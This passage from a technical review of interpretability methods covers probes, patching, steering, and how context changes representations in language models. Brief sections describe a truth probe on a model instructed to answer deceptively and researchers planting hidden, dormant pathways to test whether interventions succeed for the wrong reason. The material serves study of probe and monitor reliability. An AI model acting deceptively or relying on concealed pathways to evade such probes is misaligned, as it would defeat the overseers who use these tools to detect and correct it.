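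The exception was Mamba on parity, which lost 46% on average. In one of its four runs, the network still solved the task after INLP had removed 23 directions and a new probe did no better than chance. A layer's linear encoding of the answer therefore isn't always necessary, though this was the only network in which INLP fully erased the answer without harming performance.

Jiang argues that erasing one direction can't establish necessity, whether the drop in accuracy is large or small. A large drop can still be evidence that the model uses that direction. On the third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, erasing the probe's direction lowered the Transformer's accuracy by about a third, while erasing random directions with similar variance barely changed it. The later layers evidently used the probe's direction, even though the answer remained decodable without it.

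INLP has limits too. In most combinations, it reached its 100-direction cap before probes fell to chance. Jiang allowed 256 directions in two pretrained language models fine-tuned on the tasks, but probes fell to chance in only four of 16 cases. Even when a property is no longer linearly decodable, an MLP layer may still be able to read it.

A probe's direction can also mix features that the model uses with features that it ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. They decomposed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Then they ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately,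 by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high both for the probe and for their effect on the output, which flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The first result is unsurprising, because the shared features were chosen partly for their effect on the output. The 6% is more informative, because removing the probe-only features flipped fewer answers even though it shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and removed them on the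 other half, with 12.2% of answers flipping for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

### Letter counts that don't reach the answer

A probe can sometimes read the correct answer from a model that gives a wrong one. Datta and colleagues' linear probes read how many times a letter occurs in a word, but the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested scored close to chance when asked to count. The 10,000 prompts, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", were balanced among the answers 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" most of the time, whatever the word, and Llama gave each count about equally often.

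Probes at the last token of the word were more than 80% accurate at most layers. The chance level varies by letter because the word list determines how many counts the probes choose among. For a rare letter with only the classes 0 and 1, guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost between the two tokens, but Datta and colleagues argue that the bigger problem comes later.

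Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, applied the unembedding to the activations at successive layers, and compared the probability of the model's eventual answer with that of the correct count. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen, the final layer's attention and MLP contributed about equally, while in Llama almost all of the effect came from the MLP. They concluded that late layers suppress the correct count. Versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

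The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the count is decodable. On prompts the model gets wrong, its chosen answer must end up more probable than the correct one, so a gap between their probabilities would appear somewhere in the network even if no component suppressed the correct count. Patching tests suppression more directly. Copying in the clean activation of one attention head in Qwen's final layer made the right answer less likely (a restoration of about −10% to −15%). But the patching experiments used only prompts on which the model already preferred the right answer, so this result doesn't directly explain the errors.

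The probe and the model also differ in a simpler way. Each probe counts one letter, and it learned from its training labels which directions to read for that letter. The model has to identify from the prompt which letter to count and then move the result to the last token.

### Old values in place of updated ones

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied information that comes only from the context. It used 1,200 dialogues in which a user states preferences about meals, music and learning, and later changes them. In one example, the user prefers visual learning, switches to reading, and later mentions that visual was an earlier choice. When asked for the most recent update, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". Over all the dialogues, it gave the current value 471 times and an old value of the same preference 589 times.

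A linear probe read the final-layer activation at the position where the model answers and predicted which of 21 possible values was current. On dialogues held out from its training data, the probe was right 91.2% of the time for Qwen and 89.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's own answers were right 39% of the time. On dialogues where the model had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3.2% to 6.4%, which is about chance for 21 values.

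*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) has a similar result. On prompts where a model chose the wrong one of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on its final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

Shuffled labels are a weak baseline for Guo and colleagues' probe. All the dialogues came from one generator, which repeated an outdated value near the question in half of the conditions. The probe may have learned from its labels to discount a value repeated this way, whereas the model had no such training. The probe would then be working out part of the answer itself, as the MLP probes for disc colour did in Othello-GPT. After adjusting for prompt length, the probe also assigned the current value about 7 points less probability when the model was wrong than when it was right, so the information was somewhat less readable in those cases.

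Guo and colleagues used several interventions to find out why the model chose old values. On a simpler task, they paired 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong with versions it got right, and patched activations from the successful runs into the failed ones. Patching late layers restored 78% of the difference in the model's preference for the current value over the old one, while patching early and middle layers restored none. Patching only the attention keys of the old values, the vectors that determine how much attention each token attracts, restored 49%, which suggests that competition for attention causes a good part of the error.

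They also steered the final-layer activation from the competing value towards the current one, using the difference between the probe's weights for the two. With $\alpha=0.4$, this removed the original kind of error 39.5 points more often than random steering in Qwen and 69.5 points more often in Llama. Steering in a middle layer had almost no effect. They used the known answer to choose the direction and applied it just before the output, so this shows only that the output can still change at that stage.

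Redirecting attention gave better evidence about the cause. Increasing selected heads' attention to the current value and reducing it to the old ones raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%. In Qwen2.5-14B, a simpler version with a fixed adjustment raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.7%. This intervention makes the model retrieve the current value again from earlier in the dialogue. It shows that the choice depends on attention, but it does not show whether the model could have used the information the probe had already found at the final position.

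The probing results cover only open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models make related mistakes on harder material. In logs of 2,048 warehouse and software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. Nobody has shown whether the correct state is decodable inside those models when they fail.

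### When the intervention itself misleads

An intervention can push an activation outside the range that the model produces on real text, and later layers may respond in ways they otherwise never would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. They found such shifts in real models with three common kinds of intervention. A shift is harmless if it lies along directions that later layers ignore, but other shifts may produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

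*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. But even a tiny change to an activation would usually prevent an exact match, so the more important question is whether the later layers respond abnormally.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had succeeded through them. The distance between the altered activation and natural ones did not help identify these false successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so the false successes tended to lie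 closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

Liu and Chen's test restricts later neurons to the range they show on natural text and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. It detected false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

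The risk of a misleading success is greatest when researchers search for a direction that produces the expected answer. Distributed alignment search does this by training a direction until patching along it changes the output as predicted. On the he-or-she task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, except when those pathways kept every neuron in range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a subject–verb agreement task for one version of the search, which researchers had barred from using the main directions. Misleading successes therefore seem rare for ordinary interventions on these models, although the test could have missed those that keep every neuron in range.

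Some precautions reduce the risk that an intervention changes a model's output merely by making its activations abnormal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares interventions at the token that affects a model's stated confidence with the same interventions at the next token. Both moved activations about equally far from normal, but only those at the first token changed the stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the effect. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), steering in a straight line moved activations off the curved surface where natural ones lie. Steering along the surface moved the model's answers smoothly through ordered concepts such as the days of the week. Similar concerns apply to interventions on graph-like representations that a model forms from its prompt.

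General disruption more easily explains a loss of accuracy than a specific new answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a damaged network would be unlikely to produce by accident. But a specific answer doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, since Liu and Chen designed many of the hidden pathways they built to push the model towards the expected answer.

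## How context can change a value or its encoding

Both interventions and ordinary text can push an activation outside the range on which researchers fitted a probe. When a probe's reading changes in a new context, the new reading may be right because the value changed, or wrong because only its encoding changed.

Let $v$ be the value of a variable, such as which drawer Mira's key is in, and let $E_c(v)$ be the activation that encodes this value in context $c$, leaving out everything else the activation contains. A probe $g$ fitted in context $c_0$ has learned to undo the encoding there:

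$$g(E_{c_0}(v)) = v.$$

If a new context $c_1$ changes only $v$, the probe will output the new drawer. If $c_1$ changes the encoding instead, $g(E_{c_1}(v))$ may be any drawer, even though the key hasn't moved and a probe fitted in $c_1$ could output the correct one.

Whether a probe's reading is wrong also depends on which variable the probe is meant to measure. If a story places Paris in Spain, a probe that switches to "false" for "Paris is in France" is wrong if it is meant to track facts about the world, but not if it is meant to track what the story implies.

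### Four points in a new context

In the earlier difference-of-means example, two true statements lie at $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$, two false ones lie at $(-1,1)$ and $(-3,1)$, and the probe predicts "true" when the first coordinate is above 0. If the prompt made the statement at $(-1,1)$ true and its activation moved to $(1,1)$, the same probe would correctly change its answer to "true".

In the table, the statements keep their truth values and only the encoding changes. Researchers fit a frozen probe once and apply it unchanged, but they train a refitted probe again in the new context.

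| Change of encoding | True statements | False statements | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refitted probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3,1), (1,1) | (−1,1), (−3,1) | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Add 4 to the first coordinate | (7,1), (5,1) | (3,1), (1,1) | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| Move the separation to the second coordinate | (1,3), (1,1) | (1,−1), (1,−3) | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
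| Swap the two groups | (−1,1), (−3,1) | (3,1), (1,1) | 0% | 0 | 100% |

After the shift, every score is positive, so the frozen probe labels all four statements true. But the true statements still score higher than the false ones, and raising the threshold to 4 would separate them correctly. When the separation moves to the second coordinate, all four statements score 1 and no threshold can separate them. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the AUROC is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

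The swap makes the probe wrong about every statement, although reversing the probe's sign would make it right about all of them. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this also happens in real models. Factual and non-factual answers can switch sides along a fixed direction during a conversation, while answers to generic questions stay in roughly the same positions.

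### How earlier words get into a token's vector

Context can reach a token's vector only through attention, and the matrix $W_O W_V$ that a head applies to what it copies can change the encoding on the way. Suppose the vector for "Alice" records that she is tall along the direction $(1,0)$, and a head copies this to a later token using

$$W_O W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The copy at the later token is $(0,1)$, so tallness is now in the second coordinate. A probe that reads tallness from the first coordinate works at "Alice" but does not detect it at the later token. This is the moved separation case in the table.

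Information from the text can be copied this way several times before it affects an answer. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced these copies in Gemma-2 2B on prompts that give a few examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new country. To cut the connection from one position to a later one, they replaced what the later position receives from the earlier one through attention with activations computed on a prompt of random words.

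In one experiment, researchers first kept only three kinds of connections in the model: those within each example, those from each example's output to the end of the prompt, and those from the new input to the end. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three of the five tasks, but less than 60% on naming capital cities and capitalising words. When the prompt had ten examples, restoring the connections between them raised this to at least 90% on every task. The examples mostly influence one another in the lower half of the network, and the higher layers combine them. So the vector for the third capital city in a list depends on the pairs before it, and the model needs some of that information for the task.

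### Early studies of words in context

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how far ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 had moved away from fixed word vectors. If $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are the activations of one word at one layer in $n$ different sentences, the word's self-similarity is their average cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(h_j,h_k).$$

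Ethayarajh measured how much context changes a word's activations using self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between the word's activations in different contexts. Self-similarity equals 1 if context has no effect. It can also be high when context does have an effect, because activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the word. In GPT-2's last layer, even two random words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words.

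After this correction, self-similarity was lower in the higher layers of all three models, so a word's vector depends more on context in those layers. On average, the best single vector for a word accounted for less than 5% of the variation among its activations. Words such as "the" and "of" varied the most, although they have few meanings. This suggests that the variety of contexts a word appears in matters more than its number of meanings.

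A probe can keep working even when a word's vector changes a lot, because the vector can move far without moving along the probe's direction. For example, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo's vectors still tagged words accurately in new sentences.

Around the same time, researchers began to probe a word's vector for properties of the words around it. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, used five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained MLP probes on one position at a time. A probe might predict, for example, whether the subject is singular from the vector for "questioned". They used past-tense verbs, which have the same form after singular and plural subjects, so the verb's form did not indicate the subject's number. Probes on fixed word vectors performed at chance at every position except the subject's.

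Because GPT reads from left to right, probes on its vectors performed at chance before the subject appeared. From the subject onwards, they identified the subject's number and gender almost perfectly. They identified whether the subject was a living thing more accurately from the vectors of later words than from the subject's own vector. Inserting extra words, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", hardly changed GPT's results.

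Klafka and Ettinger's results count against memorisation as the full explanation for their probes' accuracy. The probes had 1,024 hidden units and each task used only 100 target words, so a probe might have recognised the noun from the verb's vector and memorised whether it was singular. But probes trained to name the subject from 30 candidates scored far above chance and well below 100%, so the grammatical features were easier to read than the noun's identity.

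Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small MLP probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector alone, choosing among 8,282 words. With BERT, the best probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two positions away and 14.7% for words three away. At BERT's input layer, before any attention, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

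A probe for grammatical structure might use information about neighbouring words and learn the grammar from its training labels. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, and they argue that none of the usual baselines can rule it out. Control tasks, for example, don't test whether a probe uses the neighbouring words.

They also found that limiting the training data doesn't favour the layers thought to encode grammar. With up to 1,024 examples, probes for the type of grammatical relation between two words did better on BERT's input layer than on layer 6. If layer 6 represented the relation more directly, a probe should have needed fewer examples there.

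The hypothesis is hard to rule out completely without understanding everything a model does, but researchers can test particular shortcuts, as Wang and colleagues did for the last word before a verb. A probe that relies on neighbouring words can also fail in a new kind of text because the surrounding words are different, even if neither the value nor its encoding has changed.

### When the correct reading depends on the text

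Some variables, such as whether an article supports a claim in its summary, have no value until the model reads a particular text. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a source document followed by a continuation and trained a linear probe on the activation at the final token of the last sentence. That token is typically a full stop, whose embedding doesn't indicate whether the source supports the claim.

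They used 1,000 examples from each of two collections of news articles. GPT-4.1 models wrote the endings, some faithful to the article and others with an invented detail. They also built ContraTales, 2,000 short stories in which the last sentence may contradict something earlier. In one, a man who has been bald for ten years goes for a haircut, which would be unremarkable in a story about someone else.

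They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of "unsupported" verdicts that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of unsupported sentences that the probe catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Across all layers of Gemma-2-9B, the best F1 was 0.98 on one of the news collections and 0.70 on ContraTales. In a separate comparison with other methods, the probe reached 0.99 and 0.75. The larger Gemma-2-27B reached 0.84 on ContraTales.

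The ContraTales scores are weaker than they look. If half the examples are unsupported, a probe that labels them all unsupported has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.70 could come from a probe that is right 70% of the time or from one that labels nearly everything unsupported. The best rival method on ContraTales, which measures how many words the ending shares with the source, scored 0.66, so it may detect very little.

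The news scores are too high to be explained by guessing, but they might be explained by the wording of the sentences. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that sentences a language model has written to contain a false detail may have recognisable quirks. None of their four rival methods uses the last sentence alone, so the comparisons don't show how well a classifier could do without the article. Pairing the same sentence with two articles, only one of which supports it, would remove any clue from the wording.

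The probe's direction may also partly track repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring passages were full of repeated phrases. In Gemma-2-2B, pushing activations strongly towards "unsupported" raised the share of summaries with unsupported claims to 86%, while pushing the other way made 84% of summaries repetitive. Sensitivity to repetition could explain part of the gap between the news articles and ContraTales, because an invented detail usually adds new words to the text, whereas a contradiction can reuse the story's words.

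A value can also change partway through a conversation, as when users in Guo and colleagues' dialogues changed their preferences. A small study posted on an online forum in 2025 tested this with the user's age. Its author trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B to classify users as children, adolescents, adults or older adults, using 600 conversations written by GPT-3.5. The author added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, and some probes were about 95% accurate.

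The author then generated conversations in which a second person takes over after two messages, four for each of the 12 possible changes of age group. When the users announced the change, for example when a boy said he was going to bed and his mother took over, the probe's prediction switched almost immediately. When they did not announce it, the switch took up to two exchanges on average, depending on the new user's age group.

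One commenter worried that the probe had relied on the added words and the topic, and asked for results on other kinds of conversation. The added words were the same in every conversation, so they can't distinguish the groups, though they may have led the model to estimate an age that it would otherwise not represent. The topic is a more serious problem because it can change along with the speaker's age. In one example, a child asks about a pirate teddy bear and an adult then asks for a memo about project deadlines. A probe that reads only the topic would switch at the same point as one that reads age.

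The speed of the switch is also difficult to interpret because the author counted exchanges until the probe first predicted the new group. A probe that tends to predict "adolescent" in unclear cases would appear to detect adolescents quickly. This probe did detect them immediately in every conversation, and in one it still favoured "adolescent" two messages after an adult had taken over from a child.

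### Several characters in one prompt

When a prompt describes several people, the model also has to keep track of which description belongs to whom, which researchers call binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods.

Their experiments patched the activation at the last token of a prompt, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. In one example, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks about Tim. The second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann. After copying the activation from the second prompt into the first, they looked at the answer:

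- "Jam" means that the activation held the position of Ann's clause, because the second person in the original list loves jam.
- "Ale" means that it held the name "Ann", because Ann loves ale in the original list.
- "Pie" means that it held a pointer to the answer itself.

Gemma-2-2B used all three. In a list of 20 clauses, position decided the answer near the start and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. A formula combining the three predicted the model's output probabilities with 95% agreement, and the same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

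This matters for probes because the item at a given position depends on the prompt. If every training prompt used the same list, a probe could learn that the activation for "second clause" means "jam". It would then be wrong on a reordered list, even if the model encoded "second clause" exactly as before, because it had learned to detect the position rather than the item.

The encoding also changes when a model carries information about one character forward to the next. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave 10,000 prompts to Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as brave or organised. They probed a middle-to-late layer at the full stop of each sentence for the trait of every character described so far.

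Their probe shares several sets of linear weights, or slots, across all characters and learns which slots to use for each character at a given position. It was 29.7% accurate with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the character the text was describing and high for the one described just before it, but much lower for most earlier characters. The first character was an exception and stayed readable deep into the prompt.

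The one-slot result is low partly because the probe has to give the same answer for every character at a given full stop, so it can't give both Alice's trait and Bob's. If it always predicted the current character's trait, it would be right on 32 of the 144 predictions per prompt and about one in 15 of the rest, or 27% overall.

The weights are better evidence that the encoding changes. One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one, and their weights for the same traits were nearly uncorrelated ($r=0.11$). So if Alice is brave and the text has moved on to Bob, Alice's bravery is still readable from Bob's tokens, but along a different direction. A frozen probe fitted on current characters would read Bob's trait there and miss Alice's. The two slots also differ by more than a rotation, since a rotation would preserve which traits have similar weights, and the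 correlation between the slots' similarity patterns was only 0.34.

The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Which of the two directions encodes a character's trait therefore depends on whether the text is still describing that character, regardless of which speaker introduced them.

The model uses the two copies for different purposes. When it was asked who came after Alice in a list, patching the tokens of the characters after her moved the answer towards the name expected from the patch, so the model was using the copy of Alice's information stored there. When it was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, patching Alice's own tokens changed the answer, while patching Bob's had almost no effect. A probe could have read Alice's height from Bob's tokens in both cases, but the model used the copy there only for the first question.

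Bogdan and Lindsey suspect that this limits what models can do with sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", where each object completes two facts. When asked what Bob prepares, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, and open models several times its size were often wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. A model that stored only one fact at each object and guessed the other would score 75%, so a score of 75% or lower isn't evidence that a model stores both.

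Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the comparison, usually got these sentences right. They may have stored both facts at the same token or spread them over neighbouring ones. Bogdan and Lindsey could see only the outputs of these commercial models, so they couldn't test either possibility.

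## Geometry that forms from the prompt

A prompt can attach a value, such as a drawer or a personality trait, to one object or character. It can also define how a set of words relate to one another, and the activations for those words may then take on the same arrangement. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* with a task they call in-context graph tracing.

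### Words on a grid

Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4 by 4 grid. In one example, the top row was "apple, bird, car, egg" and the row below it "house, milk, plane, opera". They then took a random walk, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the current one, and recorded a sequence that began "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Llama-3.1-8B received only this sequence, with no instructions or picture of the grid. After "milk", the valid next words are "bird", "house", "plane" and "sand". Because the layout is random, the model can't have learned it in training.

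To look for the grid inside the model, they averaged each word's activations at each layer over the 50 most recent tokens at a given point in the prompt. This window excludes activations from early in the prompt, when the model had seen little of the grid. Since some words may be missing from a single window, they ran 16 walks, each starting from a different word.

This gives 16 vectors with 4,096 coordinates each. To draw them, Park and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If $h_i$ is the average for word $i$ and $\bar h$ is the mean of all 16, the first component is the unit vector

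$$u_1=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\sum_i \big(u\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2 .$$

The second component maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to the first. A word's positions along the two components are its coordinates in the drawing. Unlike a probe, PCA uses no labels, so it can't learn the grid from the data it is fitted to.

Park and colleagues show drawings for prompts of 200, 400 and 1,400 tokens. At 1,400 tokens, the averages from layer 26 of 32 form a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts) independently reproduces the grid from the last 200 positions of the prompt, but attributes it to a simple mechanism for copying word pairs.

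In another version, ten fruits and vegetables formed a ring, and the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were nearly opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

### Measuring the fit with Dirichlet energy

A drawing can be misleading, so Park and colleagues also calculated how close neighbouring words are in the full activation space. Let $A_{i,j}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The Dirichlet energy of the averages is

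$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{i,j}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2 ,$$

which counts each pair of neighbours twice. It is low when neighbours have similar vectors.

If each activation in the chain apple–bird–milk is a single number, and the three words are at 0, 1 and 2, each of the two links contributes $1^2$ twice, so the energy is 4. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Apple, bird, milk | Energy | Standardised energy |
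|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | undefined |

Putting the words in the wrong order raises the energy. But the energy also falls if all the vectors move closer together, and it reaches its minimum of zero when they are identical and contain no information about the chain. To exclude this trivial minimum, Park and colleagues repeated the calculation after standardising the activations (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation). Shrinking the arrangement does not change the standardised energy, which is undefined for identical vectors because their standard deviation is zero. The standardised curves looked similar to the originals but were noisier, especially for the ring.

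Park and colleagues compared the energy with the model's accuracy, defined as the total probability the model gives to valid next words. On the grid, the ring and a honeycomb of 30 words, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Four other Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters showed the same order. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. The timing fits this account, but it would also fit two separate processes that both depend on prompt length and take effect at different lengths.

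They also tested whether the model might just be repeating neighbours it had already seen. If one sighting of a word were enough, and each of $n$ words were equally likely at every step, the expected accuracy after $l$ tokens would be

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

If a model copied perfectly after a word's first appearance, its accuracy on a grid of 25 words would be 64% after 25 tokens and 98% after 100. Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then abruptly, which doesn't fit this prediction or the version that requires two appearances. These results rule out perfect copying after one or two appearances, but not a copying mechanism that becomes more reliable as the prompt grows.

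The link between low energy and the drawings is partly mathematical. Park and colleagues proved that if the averages have the lowest possible energy while keeping a minimum spread in several directions, their principal components are the graph's lowest-energy patterns, excluding the constant one. In Llama, the absolute cosine similarity between the components and these patterns was about 0.95 for the grid, 0.93 to 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the honeycomb.

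This may also explain why the drawn grid is wider in the middle than at the edges. The lowest-energy patterns of a 4 by 4 grid put its columns at 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, up to a common scale, and its rows likewise, so the middle gap is the widest even if every word is equally common. Park and colleagues instead attribute the distortion to frequency, because a random walk visits the inner words more often than the outer ones.

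Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a theory of why the energy falls. They assume that each word attends to a fixed set of related words, roughly in proportion to how often those words have occurred. They prove that a word's activations at a given layer then converge to a single vector as the prompt grows, with error shrinking like $1/\sqrt{k}$ at position $k$. Repeated mixing over the layers favours arrangements in which neighbours have similar activations. The theory doesn't explain where this attention pattern comes from, and its main version leaves out residual connections. In real models, the assumed pattern accounts for more than 70% of attention connections.

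The geometry also appears in newer models. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found it in three Gemma-3 models and OLMo-2-13B, on grids and straight lines of 16 and 25 words. As well as Dirichlet energy, they measured the correlation between the distance between two words' activations and the number of steps between the words on the graph. This correlation also reflects whether words far apart on the graph have activations that are far apart, which Dirichlet energy does not measure. In some combinations of model and graph, the geometry formed early and then deteriorated as the prompt grew longer.

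### Days of the week in a new order

Unlike the words on the grid, the days of the week already have an order. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models' activations for the seven days lie on a circle in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a new ring, in which no day is next to its calendar neighbours, and gave Llama random pairs of neighbouring days from that ring.

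At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle, and lines joining days that are neighbours in the new ring formed a star across it. In the third and fourth components, the same lines formed a ring. These plots alone would be weak evidence, since seven points in six dimensions can form many shapes when viewed from different angles. But Park and colleagues also measured the energy separately in each pair of components. As the prompt grew, the energy of the new ring fell in components three and four, but not in the first two.

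The stored order and the order given in the prompt can therefore coexist in the same activations along different directions. A frozen probe that reads a day's calendar position from the first two components could keep working, but it would not detect the prompt's order. A probe for that order would have to be fitted on prompts that use it, because another prompt could define a different one.

PCA ranks components by how much the vectors vary along them, not by their effect on the output. The calendar accounted for more of the variation among the seven averages than the new ring did, but the model's predictions followed the calendar only early in the prompt and switched to the new ring once the prompt was long enough.

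The stored circle seems to consist of seven separate states rather than a continuous scale. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also took thousands of web text excerpts ending in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted all seven activations together but didn't rotate them around the circle. In ordinary text, context seems to change the encoding of days mostly by a common shift, which can make a frozen probe's threshold wrong but doesn't change its ranking of the days.

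A stated rule can have a stronger effect than examples. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the normal calendar no longer applied and listed the days in a scrambled order. For every pair of days, they measured how far apart the average activations were and how far apart the days were on a circle, then calculated the rank correlation between the two distances. In Gemma-31B, at the last token of the prompt, the correlation was 0.87 for a circle in the scrambled order and −0.03 for one in calendar order. The scrambled order also dominated when the rest of the prompt only mentioned a day or told a short story. When the rule instead arranged the days in a family tree, the activations grouped them by their depth in the tree.

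Park and colleagues found instead that the calendar order stays dominant, but they averaged activations at the day names. In Gemma-31B, the activations at the day names also kept the calendar order, and the scrambled order became dominant only towards the end of the sentence. Probes on the word "Monday" and on the final token could therefore recover different orders for the days.

Model size matters too. With the same kind of rule, the correlation with the scrambled order was only 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the calendar circle.

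### Trajectories that straighten with context

Averages for each word leave out the order in which the model reads the tokens. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, instead followed the path that activations take from one token to the next in Gemma-2-27B. If $x_k$ is the activation for token $k$ at some layer, the step from it is $v_k=x_{k+1}-x_k$, and the curvature at that point is the angle between successive steps:

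$$c_k=\arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right).$$

The angle between consecutive steps is 0° on a straight line and 90° at a right-angled turn. Unrelated activations of equal length would give about 120°, because each step partly undoes the one before it. Hosseini and colleagues define straightening as the average curvature at the first layer minus the average at a later one. A straighter path might make the next token easier to predict, since the next activation would lie roughly in the direction of the last step.

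On 600 narrative passages, the paths straightened most in layers 15 to 25 of the model's 46. The effect shrank when the researchers shuffled the tokens within each passage, so it depends on their order.

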